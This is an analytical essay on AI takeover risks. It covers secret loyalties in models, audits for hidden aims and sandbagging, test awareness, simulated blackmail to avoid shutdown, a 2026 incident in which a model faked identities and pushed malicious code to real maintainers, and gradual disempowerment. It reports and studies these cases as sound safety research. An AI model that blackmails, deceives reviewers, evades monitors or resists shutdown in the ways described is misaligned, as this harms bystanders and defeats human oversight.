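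AI could also have a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve one person, group or AI while appearing to serve its official users. Forethought thinks an executive at a leading AI company is the person most likely to create one. Once AI did most of the company's research, the executive could order it to build the loyalty into the next generation of models, which would build it into the generation after that. An army might later test the company's drone software thoroughly and find nothing, because the models that wrote it already had the secret loyalty and designed the software to pass the tests. At Anthropic, people still supervise the research that Claude leads and could notice such an order.

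Finally, a few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves. They could use it to hack the army's robots, many of which might share the same flaws if one company's AI had designed them all. They could also build weapons in automated factories, with no workers to report them. In one of Forethought's scenarios, which doesn't need robots, most officers take advice from the same AI system, and the plotters hack it to tell all of them at once that the rest of the army already supports the coup.

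### Whether a misaligned AI could do the same

Davidson and his co-authors think most of these routes would also serve a misaligned AI, and they are clearly right about secret loyalties. An AI that designs its successor could make that successor serve its own aims instead of an executive's, as Agent-4 does in AI 2027. Forethought's January 2026 research note, *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning*, lists a misaligned AI among the possible attackers, alongside foreign hackers and company employees. *AI Integrity* (2026) also lists a misaligned AI, with the same direct access to training data and equipment as a human insider. If caught, the AI risks retraining or shutdown instead of the prosecution a human insider would face.

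The definition in *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* covers only loyalties that somebody installed on purpose. An AI whose aims went wrong by accident during training would not have a secret loyalty in this sense, but it could install one in its successor.

The scenario with the officers' adviser applies even more easily to a misaligned AI, because an adviser with its own aims would not need anybody to hack it. Hacking robots would work for an AI too. Secret factories would be harder, since an executive can sign contracts and tell staff not to ask questions, while an AI would have to forge the executive's instructions or find somebody to act for it. The scenario in which an AI openly obeys a president does not apply directly, because a misaligned AI would have to pretend to obey until the president had replaced the people who could have stopped it.

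A coup would also take far fewer machines than self-sufficiency. A battalion usually has fewer than 1,000 soldiers, so a few thousand robots might be able to replace the battalions that have been enough in past coups. Cotra and Lee think AI now needs tens of millions of people, so an AI might be able to seize a government years before it could manage without the people that government rules. But a coup may take more robots than this comparison suggests, because small forces have succeeded when other soldiers stood aside, and soldiers might be much less willing to do so for machines.

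Robots surrounding a parliament would be an open attack, even if nobody died. Institutional capture would be a president's AI advisers gradually helping him escape the control of the courts and the legislature while serving aims of their own. Forethought describes both as routes to a coup, so an AI's need for people is not by itself a reason to expect institutional capture rather than an open attack.

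### A plotter who relies on AI

Forethought accepts that someone could stage a coup with an AI without knowing that it was only pretending to be on his side. The plotter might hold power for a while before the AI took it for itself.

Commenters on the report explained that the plotter would struggle to prevent this because he has to trust the AI to carry out the coup and can't easily use people to monitor it, since most of them would oppose the coup. He might also make the AI more dangerous by training it to hide its loyalties and pass audits, rushing it into the army without proper checks, or following plans he doesn't fully understand.

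These are good reasons to think a plotter could not control a misaligned AI, but weaker reasons to think his AI would be misaligned, although training it to deceive people would probably make that more likely. If the AI did what he wanted, he would end up as a dictator who needed almost nobody, which is the outcome the report is mainly about.

The commenters disagreed about what people could infer from a coup that seemed to give the plotter what he wanted. One argued that if the AI could have kept the country but gave it to him, its developers had probably succeeded in aligning it. Another replied that the AI might still find him useful. I think the reply is stronger for an AI that depends on people, because a human leader can command the police, sign treaties and keep the power stations staffed while the AI gives up very little.

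 A coup could therefore look for years like one man's seizure of power, and even he might not know otherwise.

### Searching a model for a hidden aim

A hidden loyalty or aim is useful only while nobody finds it. To test how well hidden aims can be detected, researchers have planted them in models and asked other people or AI systems to look for them.

In a 2025 Anthropic experiment, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers, then trained it not to admit this. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. According to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), the three teams that could examine the model's internal workings and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not.

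Sheshadri and colleagues repeated the search on a larger scale, with an AI as the investigator. They made 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One behaviour was a secret loyalty, a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. Another was scepticism about specific laws to regulate AI, which would be a useful bias in an AI that advised a ministry. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. In 35.5% of attempts, at least one guess was right. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by having another AI write many varied pieces of text for the model to continue.

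Allowing ten guesses is generous, since a minister could hardly act on ten suspicions when at least nine were probably wrong. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. With the hardest group of models, the investigator succeeded in only 22.2% of attempts on average, and no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than about two percentage points. Tools for looking inside the models helped with some of the easier ones. With one of these, the investigator found the bias against AI regulation in one of 16 attempts through conversation alone, and in eight of 16 with a tool that picks out recognisable concepts in the model's internal activity.

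Lamerton and Roger (2026) ran the most direct test of a secret loyalty in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*. They trained three sizes of the open model Qwen 2.5 to favour a particular politician. When a user held extreme views that would help the politician if acted on, the model encouraged the user to act, even violently. It did this in about 70% of such conversations, but in at most 1% when they involved a different politician.

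Auditors who could only exchange text with the models tried five fixed techniques, including direct questioning. They never found the loyalty unless they knew which politician the model favoured, even if they knew what triggered it. When they knew the politician, their best result was five successes in 30 attempts (17%). An auditor without this knowledge could test every combination of possible beneficiary and trigger, but testing 100 of each, with 20 conversations per combination, would take 200,000 conversations.

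Someone looking for an AI that serves itself already has one likely beneficiary to test, which is the AI. This helps, but in this experiment most attempts failed even when the beneficiary was known. A misaligned AI might also want something that nobody would think to test for.

Checking the training data worked better. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated samples of 100 conversations for how worrying they were. When an eighth of the data promoted the loyalty, five of the seven conversations rated most worrying came from that part. When about 3% of the data promoted it, one of the three rated most worrying came from that part. One such conversation is enough to start an investigation, but Lamerton and Roger warn that a more sophisticated attacker might use data that looks harmless. If a misaligned AI's aims emerged by accident, there might be no planted conversations to find.

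### Accusing innocent models

Every model that Anthropic's teams and the AuditBench investigator examined had something to hide, so they did not have to decide whether a model was innocent. The UK AI Security Institute made its test harder by including innocent models. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes how one team prepared five models, two of which deliberately did badly on some tests of ability. Researchers call this sandbagging, and Forethought worries that a small group could use it to hide how capable its AI was. The other three models did not sandbag, but the team could give them harmless quirks, such as switching languages, to confuse the investigators.

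In 160 person-hours, the investigators classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagging model and wrongly flagging all three normal ones. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they got two right, which was still worse than chance. But they found that training a sandbagging model on a single correct answer restored its full performance. Developers may therefore be able to remove some hidden behaviour even if they can't tell which models have it.

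False accusations matter because people have to act on what auditors find. In AI 2027, the committee keeps using Agent-4 partly because the evidence against it is inconclusive. Auditors who had recently falsely accused three models would have even more trouble persuading such a committee to shut down a profitable model.

### Aims that nobody planted

In a real audit, nobody knows whether there is anything to find. Anthropic's teams had good reason to keep looking, but a company's auditors eventually have to stop. If they have found nothing by then, the model may be harmless, or they may not have searched well enough.

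A planted aim may be easier to find than one that developed by itself. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow extra training changes a small part of a model in ways that researchers can interpret, while an aim that emerged during ordinary training might be more spread out. But a planted aim could also be harder to find, because a model can be trained to hide something without having to reason about it, as Taylor and colleagues did when they trained models to hide their abilities. A model that planned its deception in writing might give itself away, or might adapt to whatever the investigators tried. These success rates therefore don't give a reliable estimate of the chance of catching a misaligned AI.

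The planted loyalties were also narrow, as Lamerton and Roger's models served their politician in only one kind of conversation. An AI that had captured a ministry would look for opportunities in all its work and choose its own methods. According to *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, it is still an open question whether researchers can build a model with such a broad loyalty. A broad loyalty might leave more evidence than a narrow one, but each piece could look like an ordinary error of judgment.

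AI can also come to favour somebody without anyone intending it. In July 2025, people found that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, consulted Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said this was unintended and came from the model's knowledge of who had made it.

### Models that recognise tests

According to Taylor and colleagues, researchers had found by late 2025 that leading models could recognise signs of an evaluation and sometimes behaved differently during one. This is a growing problem for auditors, because an AI with hidden aims could behave well in tests and pursue those aims elsewhere.

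Suppose an AI adviser would slant one in ten of its real briefings to a ministry, however well it could recognise tests. If it couldn't recognise them at all, auditors who gave it 100 test briefings would almost certainly catch it. If it recognised 90% of the tests and behaved well in those, it would slant only 1% of the test briefings, and the auditors would have a 37% chance of seeing nothing wrong. If it recognised 99%, that chance would rise to about 90%.

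More tests would help only if the AI sometimes failed to recognise them. Auditors could make tests more realistic, but an AI that is getting better at understanding its situation may still recognise them. Auditors could also study what the AI does in real work, or examine its internal activity, which does not require it to choose to misbehave during a test.

### Safeguards against people and against AI

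Forethought recommends rules for how people may use AI, technical measures to enforce them, and wider access so that no small group has the best AI to itself. Many of the rules would do little to expose an AI acting for itself. An obedient AI might refuse to help with a coup because its developers had told it to refuse, but a misaligned AI could ignore that instruction. Forethought also wants AI systems to alert outsiders if somebody asks for help with a coup. A misaligned AI would not report itself, although another AI might.

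Audits could expose both kinds of threat, because investigators can look for a hidden aim without knowing whether a person or an AI put it there. Forethought wants auditors to see a model's internal workings, its training data, and the code that produced it. Anthropic's experiment supports this, since the only team without such access failed. But auditors will probably use AI for much of the work, and if they use a disloyal model from the same company, it could hide what it finds. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* therefore recommends that governments get their testing tools from an independent source.

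The most useful safeguard for a captured ministry may be to record what the AI does and review the records later. Forethought suggests this because some misuse becomes visible only over many sessions. The same is true of slanted briefings. The records also come from real work, so an AI gains nothing by recognising tests. Reviewers would have to look for AI actions that nobody requested, as well as suspicious requests from users. Records of who uses computing power, and for what, could also reveal work that no person had ordered.

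Forethought also suggests taking a digital fingerprint of each finished model, which would show whether anyone, human or AI, had altered it later. It would not reveal an aim that the model already had. Dividing development between separate teams, with several people checking the code, would make it harder for an AI to pass its aims on to its successor, but would add to the human review that already slows development.

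Armies could buy AI from several companies and have the systems monitor each other. This would protect them against one disloyal supplier, but less well against AIs that made a deal with each other, as the American and Chinese AIs do in AI 2027. Forethought proposes simple off-switches that people control remotely and that don't rely on the AI's judgment. These would let people act on what an audit had found, though they would not reveal a hidden loyalty themselves.

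Human coups and misaligned AI call for different policies on whether to merge AI development into a single national project. Forethought opposes merging unless it is necessary to reduce other risks, because whoever ran the project might be able to seize power and no outsider would be capable enough to check its models. But it accepts that a single project could ease the race between companies and spend more on safety, which would help against misaligned AI. A government that feared misaligned AI more than a coup by its own officials might choose to merge the projects, and would then have no rival developer to check its only AI for hidden loyalties.

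## Tests in which AI systems put pressure on people

To capture a ministry, an AI needs particular people to cooperate. The minister has to sign the ruling, and an official who doubts the forecast has to let it pass. Slanted briefings may be enough for a while, but someone is likely to refuse eventually. In tests, AI models have threatened or deceived people who got in their way. They did this in simulated companies in 2025, and one did it to the developers of a real software project in July 2026.

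### Blackmail in a simulated company

In *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch, Wright and colleagues (2025) tested how models behaved as email agents inside invented companies. Each model had a harmless business goal, could read sensitive messages and could send email without anyone's approval. The researchers then gave the model a reason to act against the company, which either planned to replace it with a newer model or changed direction in a way that conflicted with the model's goal.

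In the best-known scenario, the model learned that a manager was about to shut it down and was having an affair. The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 4 drafted an email threatening to reveal the affair unless the shutdown stopped, though nobody had prompted it to do anything malicious. Claude Sonnet 3.6 wrote a subtler, deniable threat. Anthropic had already written in its documentation for Claude Opus 4 that the model would "often" attempt blackmail in such a situation, a passage Willison quotes in *Agentic Misalignment*.

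The researchers tested 16 models from Anthropic and other developers. Models from every developer turned against the company in at least some cases, according to beSpacific's *Agentic Misalignment*, a repost of the paper's highlights. In those cases, malicious behaviour was the only way for the model to avoid replacement or reach its goal. The experiments therefore provide some evidence of how models behave in that situation, but very little evidence of how often an AI in a real office would face it.

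Blackmail is also a crude way to control an institution, because the victim knows about the threat and may report it. This is why Agent-5 is so wary of blackmail in AI 2027.

Critics can fairly call the scenario contrived, since few managers would leave evidence of an affair in emails that the AI system they are about to switch off can read. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment-science team who said the exercise was meant to produce something to describe to policymakers, with results "visceral enough to land with people". A demonstration designed to be vivid can still be a real result, but the models threatened only fictional people.

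### The maintainer who said no

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well seven models could hack. Each had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute had deliberately left internet access on, partly so that the models could download tools, and had switched off the filters that developers use to block dangerous behaviour. In 10 of 122 runs, a model took action against real people or organisations. Nine of the 10 were among the 43 runs of Claude Mythos 5, a figure that also appears in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The tenth involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

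In the most serious run, the instructions wrongly prohibited the intended solution. Mythos 5 first tried permitted methods, which failed. It then found that a machine in the test network was contacting GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and concluded that the machine might download malicious code from a project there. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), which summarises Anthropic's account, adds that the project belonged to developers who had nothing to do with the test.

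A maintainer must approve any change to such a project. Mythos 5 researched the maintainers, submitted a change containing malicious code, and emailed them while posing as a human user. An outside developer examined other code that the model had uploaded and warned the maintainers that it was malicious. Mythos 5 carried on, telling a maintainer, "I don't think your warning is fair," according to Constantin (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*. It invented a second person, who vouched for the change by email and in the public discussion. When a reviewer pointed out problems, the model called them an honest mistake and pretended to fix them while trying to put the malicious code back, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The maintainer never approved the change, and Mythos 5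 was still pressing for approval when it reached the limit on how much text it could process and the run ended.

A maintainer is like the minister in the captured energy ministry on a smaller scale, because other people rely on what the maintainer approves. Faking a supporter is also closer to capture than blackmail is, because a manager who receives a threat knows that somebody wants something, while a maintainer fooled by the second account would have believed that independent users liked the change. Bot Mutiny reported that Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" and had not seen a model try this kind of manipulation on real people before.

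One refusal stopped this attempt, but an AI that can easily invent identities could try other projects until somebody approved its code. Similarly, an AI looking for a host needs only one government to accept. This approach works only where many different people could give the AI what it wants. An energy ministry has one minister, and if she refuses, the AI has to change her mind or bypass her.

An AI might not always need a person. In five of the eight other Mythos 5 runs that Anthropic examined, the model expected an AI to review its code and tried to plant instructions to steer the reviewer, according to XenoSpectrum. One agent also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused the accounts it left behind. These agents all had the same task, so this is weak evidence that AIs with different aims would cooperate.

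### Warnings that did not stop it

Mythos 5 referred to the people it was attacking as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If this was an honest mistake, better information should have stopped the attacks. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*.

During a long task, a model periodically condenses its work into a summary and continues from there. The researchers took the record of the run up to just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, edited the summary, and let the model continue in a simulation without internet access. They removed misleading words such as "persona", then added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real outsider and that the model was on the real internet. With about four additions, Mythos 5 would usually say, if asked, that the attack was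 harmful and out of bounds. Even with all 16, it continued the attack in each of 25 replays. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it stopped in 22 of 25.

The model's answers were therefore a poor guide to its conduct. Similarly, an AI adviser might correctly tell a minister that deceiving her officials would be wrong while it was deceiving them. Five of the six other models in the main comparison also attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. For three of those five, the gap between answers and conduct shrank or vanished when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real.

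Anthropic ran its own replays and found that mentioning real people had much more effect before the attack began than after. From early points in the run, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, but in only 13% after the company edited the model's earlier reasoning to mention that real people might be harmed. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped by itself in 2% of replays, and in 5% when the record made clear that it was dealing with real developers. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic suggests that a kind of "momentum" builds up. AISI made its edits after the model had chosen its target, which may be why facts alone had so little effect.

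### A task to finish

When Järviniemi and colleagues asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, it often gave bad reasons for thinking otherwise. The project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which Mythos 5 took as a sign that the maintainer was an AI planted for the exercise, though many human programmers use such assistants. It also justified attacking the maintainer by arguing that no responsible test would involve attacking a real stranger, so the maintainer could not be real.

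Every clearly invalid argument the researchers found supported the conclusion that let the model carry on. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded models for reaching conclusions that let them finish a task. They had no access to Anthropic's training data, so this remains a hypothesis.

If they are right, Mythos 5 wanted the data hidden in the test network, and the maintainer was in the way. AISI also explains the model's behaviour as an attempt to solve the challenge it had been set. An AI trying to capture an institution would need an aim that outlasted any one task, and the people it influenced would have to keep doing what it wanted. Mythos 5 sought a single approval and failed to get it. The blackmail experiments come slightly closer to a struggle for power, since some of the models were protecting their own position, but they too acted within one short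 scenario. Both cases support the narrower conclusion that a model may threaten or deceive somebody when doing so helps with its current aim.

### Did the test create the behaviour?

The July test was in some respects as artificial as the simulated company. AISI accepts that its choices partly enabled the attack. A model with no internet access could not have contacted the maintainers, and a model given a solvable task might not have tried. Anthropic says the safeguards on Fable 5, its publicly available model of the same class, would have flagged the conduct immediately.

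However, in some runs the agent behaved this way even when it had what it needed to solve the challenge as intended, so the impossible instructions do not explain everything. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone. The maintainer was not part of the test's design and had to deal with the emails and fake accounts, whatever the model believed about them.

A model could also mistake real work for a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that in 0.76% of the company's internal traffic, its models showed signs of thinking they were in a simulation. They recommend treating bad conduct as evidence of misalignment even when the model says its situation isn't real. AISI warns about similar settings, in which capable agents work inside a company or research institute with special access and fewer restrictions than the public version.

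### How newer models behaved

To see whether Mythos 5 was unusual, Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated hacking challenges and tested eight models on them. They measured how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge and examined the reasons it gave for not doing so.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back in other runs |
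|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 never delivered the code, but mainly because it ran into difficulties or expected to, so a more capable model with the same attitude might have gone ahead. Among OpenAI's models, the rate rose with capability, from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 32% for GPT-6 Astra. The 32% figure is hard to interpret because GPT-6 Astra said in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated. Opus 4.8 often ran out of room before it could finish, but it still created a fake identity in 27% of its runs and influenced a human reviewer in 6%.

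Anthropic's models improved sharply after Mythos 5. In the company's replays of the July run, newer models began the attack between 0% and 13% of the time, according to Bot Mutiny. Anthropic thinks better training may have contributed. AISI cannot tell whether it did, because the newer models also suspected much more often that their alignment was being tested. That tendency has continued. Test awareness affected Mythos 5.2's choices in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% for Opus 5, according to figures in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026).

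### What gave it away

AISI found out because its security staff received an alert on the morning of 28 July that data was leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Mythos 5 had been using Tor to get round restrictions on GitHub. The staff reviewed the run, found the malicious change, and shut down all the runs within an hour of the alert. But the unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July, and nobody had been monitoring the runs in real time for this kind of conduct.

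The emails and fake supporters did not set off any alarm at AISI. An AI that pressed officials through a ministry's ordinary email system would not need Tor, and the first warning would probably have to come from one of the officials. Reading the AI's reasoning might not help. Järviniemi and colleagues report that in a similar incident at Anthropic, the company's monitor would probably have missed what Mythos 5 was doing, because the model's reasoning made its actions look justified. In another Anthropic test, a Claude model sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. Bot Mutiny reports that it took two months to detect and report this, which the police called "unacceptable".

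Undoing the July attack was fairly easy. AISI could switch the agents off, and it worked with GitHub to remove what they had left behind and notify the users they had contacted. It has found no evidence of real-world harm, but it says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on people being vigilant. If the maintainer had approved the change, other people might have installed the malicious code before anybody noticed, and removing it from the project would not have removed it from their computers.

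A model that stops an attack may still leave damage for others to repair. In AISI's replays, models that gave up the attack typically did not undo their earlier actions against the maintainer.

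## Loss of control over institutions without a plot

In each case so far, an AI has wanted something that people might refuse it. But people could also lose control of an energy ministry whose AI system is honest and does what officials ask. Suppose data centres have come to pay most of the country's taxes. Even with an unbiased briefing, the minister puts them ahead of new housing in the queue for the grid because she needs them more than she needs the people waiting for homes. Their taxes pay for pensions, and the country would lose that revenue if they moved abroad.

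*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that something like this could happen across most large institutions, until people permanently lost their influence over them. This would be possible even if AI improved steadily and no AI sought power.

### Why institutions respond to people

People steer institutions on purpose when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think that institutions' dependence on people may be a stronger influence, though a less visible one. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so an institution that treated them badly enough would stop working. Olson's settled bandit leaves villagers enough to plant the next crop for the same reason.

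Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the US economy, so firms mostly produce what people want. Most people can spend because they earn wages, which they get because somebody wants their work. If AI could do nearly any job more cheaply, a firm that kept its human staff would lose business to one that didn't, whatever its owners preferred. Students would stop learning skills they expected AI to take over, which would give firms another reason to use AI.

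People might get little warning from wages. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise while automation spreads, then collapse before machines can do everything. People might still be richer than they are today, living off investments or state payments, while AI systems made more of the decisions about what to produce. In a worse version, AI-run firms outbid people for land and energy.

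Culture, including beliefs, habits, art and media, has also depended on people. A belief that ruined the communities holding it tended to disappear with them, which limited the harm it could do. AI systems can write, recommend and respond to material themselves, so an idea could spread without benefiting its human audience. A small example is Sydney, a volatile and sometimes hostile persona that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023. Users posted their conversations online, the posts ended up in training data, and a few lines of prompting could later produce similar behaviour in another company's model.

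Governments that needed skilled workers and willing soldiers had a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Governments funded mainly by oil depend less on their citizens' taxes and can ignore their citizens more easily. Kulveit and colleagues expect taxes on AI profits to have a similar effect. Automated police and soldiers would also replace people who can refuse an order, and could stop protests before they put pressure on the government.

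Change in one of these areas could weaken people's control over the others. Firms that profit from replacing workers can spend those profits on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies spent theirs for decades. Some remedies would create a new dependence. If the state taxed AI firms and paid everybody an income, people would rely on a government that no longer needed their taxes. If the government protected people from manipulative AI media, it would gain power over what they read. If voters took more direct control of the state to limit that power, they could govern badly if AI had misled them.

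These links can also work in people's favor. Voters who still controlled their government could tax AI firms before the firms became strong enough to stop them. Kulveit and colleagues explain how a loss of influence could spread, but not why it would spread faster than people could respond. The Effective Altruism Forum post *preconditions of gradual disempowerment* adds that the argument depends on how well institutions serve people today, since people can correct institutions only if those institutions already serve them well enough.

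### How long institutions will need people

An AI that captures a company or government from inside, as in AI 2027, has a reason to spare people while it still needs them. In Kulveit's account, people are protected because institutions need them. Automation weakens both protections, probably at different speeds.

If AI companies paid most of the taxes and software did most of the office work, a government could stop depending on most of its citizens well before AI could do without people. Oil states have already partly done this without AI. If Cotra and Lee are right that AI needs tens of millions of people, a government could look after those workers and neglect everyone else. Most people could therefore lose their political influence years before any AI could survive without humanity.

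Losing control this way would also make it easier for an AI with its own aims to seize institutions deliberately, because officials would already have stopped checking its work and the public would have little power to object.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming that technology keeps advancing while people lose influence. The assumption is doubtful if institutions neglect people too soon. Chip engineers and construction crews live among the rest of the population, so a country in serious unrest might not finish automating its factories. But a government that kept everyone fed and entertained could avoid unrest while still ignoring what people wanted.

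### Looking for trends instead of culprits

An auditor would find no hidden aim in the honest ministry's AI, because it would have none. The system would obey if the minister reordered the queue, but her staff might be unable to manage without it. Each decision to rely on it could have been sensible, and no single decision would mark the moment when people lost control.

Kulveit and colleagues therefore want researchers to track several trends at once. For the economy, they suggest measuring how much money AI systems spend without supervision and what share of major corporate decisions those systems make. For culture, the suggested measure is the share of widely read or watched material that AI creates. For the state, they would track AI's role in courts and policymaking, and the complexity of new laws, since people can't easily challenge rules they don't understand.

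Moon and Boudreaux (2026) give a more general measure in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a RAND report. They count decisive coalitions, which are groups whose members can settle a matter if they agree. In a committee of five that decides by majority, any three members are enough, so there are ten possible groups of three. If AI systems take two of the five seats, only one of those ten groups consists entirely of people. If AI systems take a third seat, none does, and the three AIs can decide everything by themselves.

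Counting the seats held by AIs would not detect an AI that has no vote but chooses which options a committee sees. Moon and Boudreaux treat this as a separate way to lose control, and Boudreaux points out in RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026) that people wouldn't know about the options the AI had left out. He suggests tracking how often people override an AI's recommendations, how long they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision the AI handles. A falling override rate could mean that officials have stopped checking the recommendations or that the recommendations have improved. An office could find out which by planting a few mistakes in the recommendations and seeing whether anyone catches them.

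Few of these measurements exist yet. The best established is the labour share, the part of income that goes to workers as pay and benefits. For American businesses outside farming, it fell from 66.2% in late 1960 to 53.7% in early 2026 (Phillips, 2026, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*). It fell again to 52.8% in the second quarter (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*).

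Most of the fall in the labour share since 1960 came before 2010, so AI can't explain it. Researchers writing on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog found that the decline since the pandemic resembled earlier ones in the respects they examined. The labour share also doesn't distinguish income that people receive as owners from income that AI systems control, so Kulveit and colleagues want statisticians to measure AI's share of the economy separately.

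Anthropic's estimate of how much of its research Claude leads is closer to what they have in mind, but it covers only one, unusual company.

There is also some evidence about individuals. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an AI tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for those that could distort users' beliefs, replace their moral judgements, or lead them to act against their own values. The most common severe problem, a risk of badly distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. Some users asked Claude to write entire romantic messages and apparently sent them word for word. A few later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

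In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, and the mix of people giving ratings may have changed. Users also approved of the moderate and severe cases more often than average. This finding is the most relevant to institutions, because a company that trained its AI to please users could unintentionally make such cases more common. The other findings are weak evidence about governments, since the problems were most common in areas like relationships and lifestyle.

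Armies may have the least time to notice a gradual loss of control. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that commanders might give up authority through changes too small to detect until afterwards, and suggests tracking the same systems over long periods.

### The cost of taking AI out

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have little influence and no realistic way to restore it. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how this might happen. Institutions hand decisions to AI because human judgement looks slow and expensive, people lose their skills from lack of practice, and eventually they can no longer challenge the AI's decisions.

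A benefits office that once needed 1,000 caseworkers to handle a million claims a year might keep only 100 after AI takes over the work. If the government then switched the AI off, those 100 could handle only 100,000 claims in the first year. Even if the office could double its staff each year until it had 1,000 again, it wouldn't be fully staffed until the fifth year, and by then 2.5 million claims would be waiting. If it had kept 500 caseworkers, it would be fully staffed in the second year, with a backlog of 500,000.

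Few ministers would accept a larger backlog to prevent a loss of control that nobody could see. They might also feel the effects of removing an AI system well before years had passed. Even the brief American cut-off of Fable 5 in June 2026 brought complaints about British hospitals losing access. A ministry could run the old system alongside the new one while it retrained people, but it would have to pay for both. A firm that did this alone might lose its customers to competitors before it finished.

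Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations test whether they could restore human decision-making, and keep the expertise they would need to do so. For the benefits office, this means paying 400 more caseworkers every year than it needs with the AI in place, to prepare for an emergency that may never happen. A finance ministry would probably see cutting those jobs as an obvious way to save money.

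Buying another company's system might stop slanted briefings, but it wouldn't help the honest ministry much, because the minister would still need the data centres' taxes. But no AI would be trying to prevent reform, so officials could discuss their plans openly and even ask the AI to help them train their replacements.

### Would honest AI advisers be enough?

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's report on coups, disputes much of this in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He accepts that people would lose their wages, but argues that some would still own companies and land, and that AI could invest on their behalf. If AIs earned money, governments could tax it. He argues that as long as people had most of the money, they would have most of the influence over which culture succeeded.

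Davidson's best argument is that if developers had solved alignment, the leaders of the United States, China and the main AI companies could ask a truthful superintelligent adviser where things were heading. The adviser would warn them if they were about to lose power, and they would be few enough to reach an agreement. He expects ordinary people to lose influence to a small elite before everyone loses it to machines. He guesses that, if alignment is solved, the loss of power by all humans is about ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

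Jan Kulveit replied that property rights and taxes both depend on the state, so people living off them would need the state's continued protection. He also doubts that people with formal power will keep real power. The British government does much of its work in the King's name, but the King decides very little of it. A commenter objected that British kings hadn't lost their powers quietly, since Charles I was executed and James II was deposed. This history supports Kulveit's claim that rulers can keep their titles after losing power, but it is poor evidence that they lose power without noticing.

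In *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, Kulveit considers what would happen if everybody had a loyal AI adviser. Companies and governments would have advisers too, and could afford better ones. Today a person suing a large company can sometimes outwit its lawyers, who are also human. If both sides used AI, the company could pay for far more thinking than the person could. Its AIs could also share information and work towards one goal, while millions of personal advisers would each serve somebody with different wishes. Kulveit thinks that personal advisers would help a little, but that people would also need a state committed to preserving their power.

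David Duvenaud, who also co-wrote the paper, argued in an interview with Wiblin that even a perfectly loyal AI adviser wouldn't end competition. It might correctly tell a company's owner that replacing the last human managers would be bad for society, and that keeping them would bankrupt the company. Davidson answers that governments can regulate companies, and that only a few countries lead in AI. This is convincing for companies within one country but less convincing for rival states, and Davidson himself describes how those states might fail to cooperate. Each state's AI would need to inspect the other's before trusting its promises, but neither state would let a foreign AI in until its own AI had checked it.

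He also imagines people choosing AIs that flatter them and play down distant risks, until companies stop selling more truthful ones. He finds this more plausible than he expected, though still unlikely. Sharma and colleagues' findings on approval ratings give this scenario some support.

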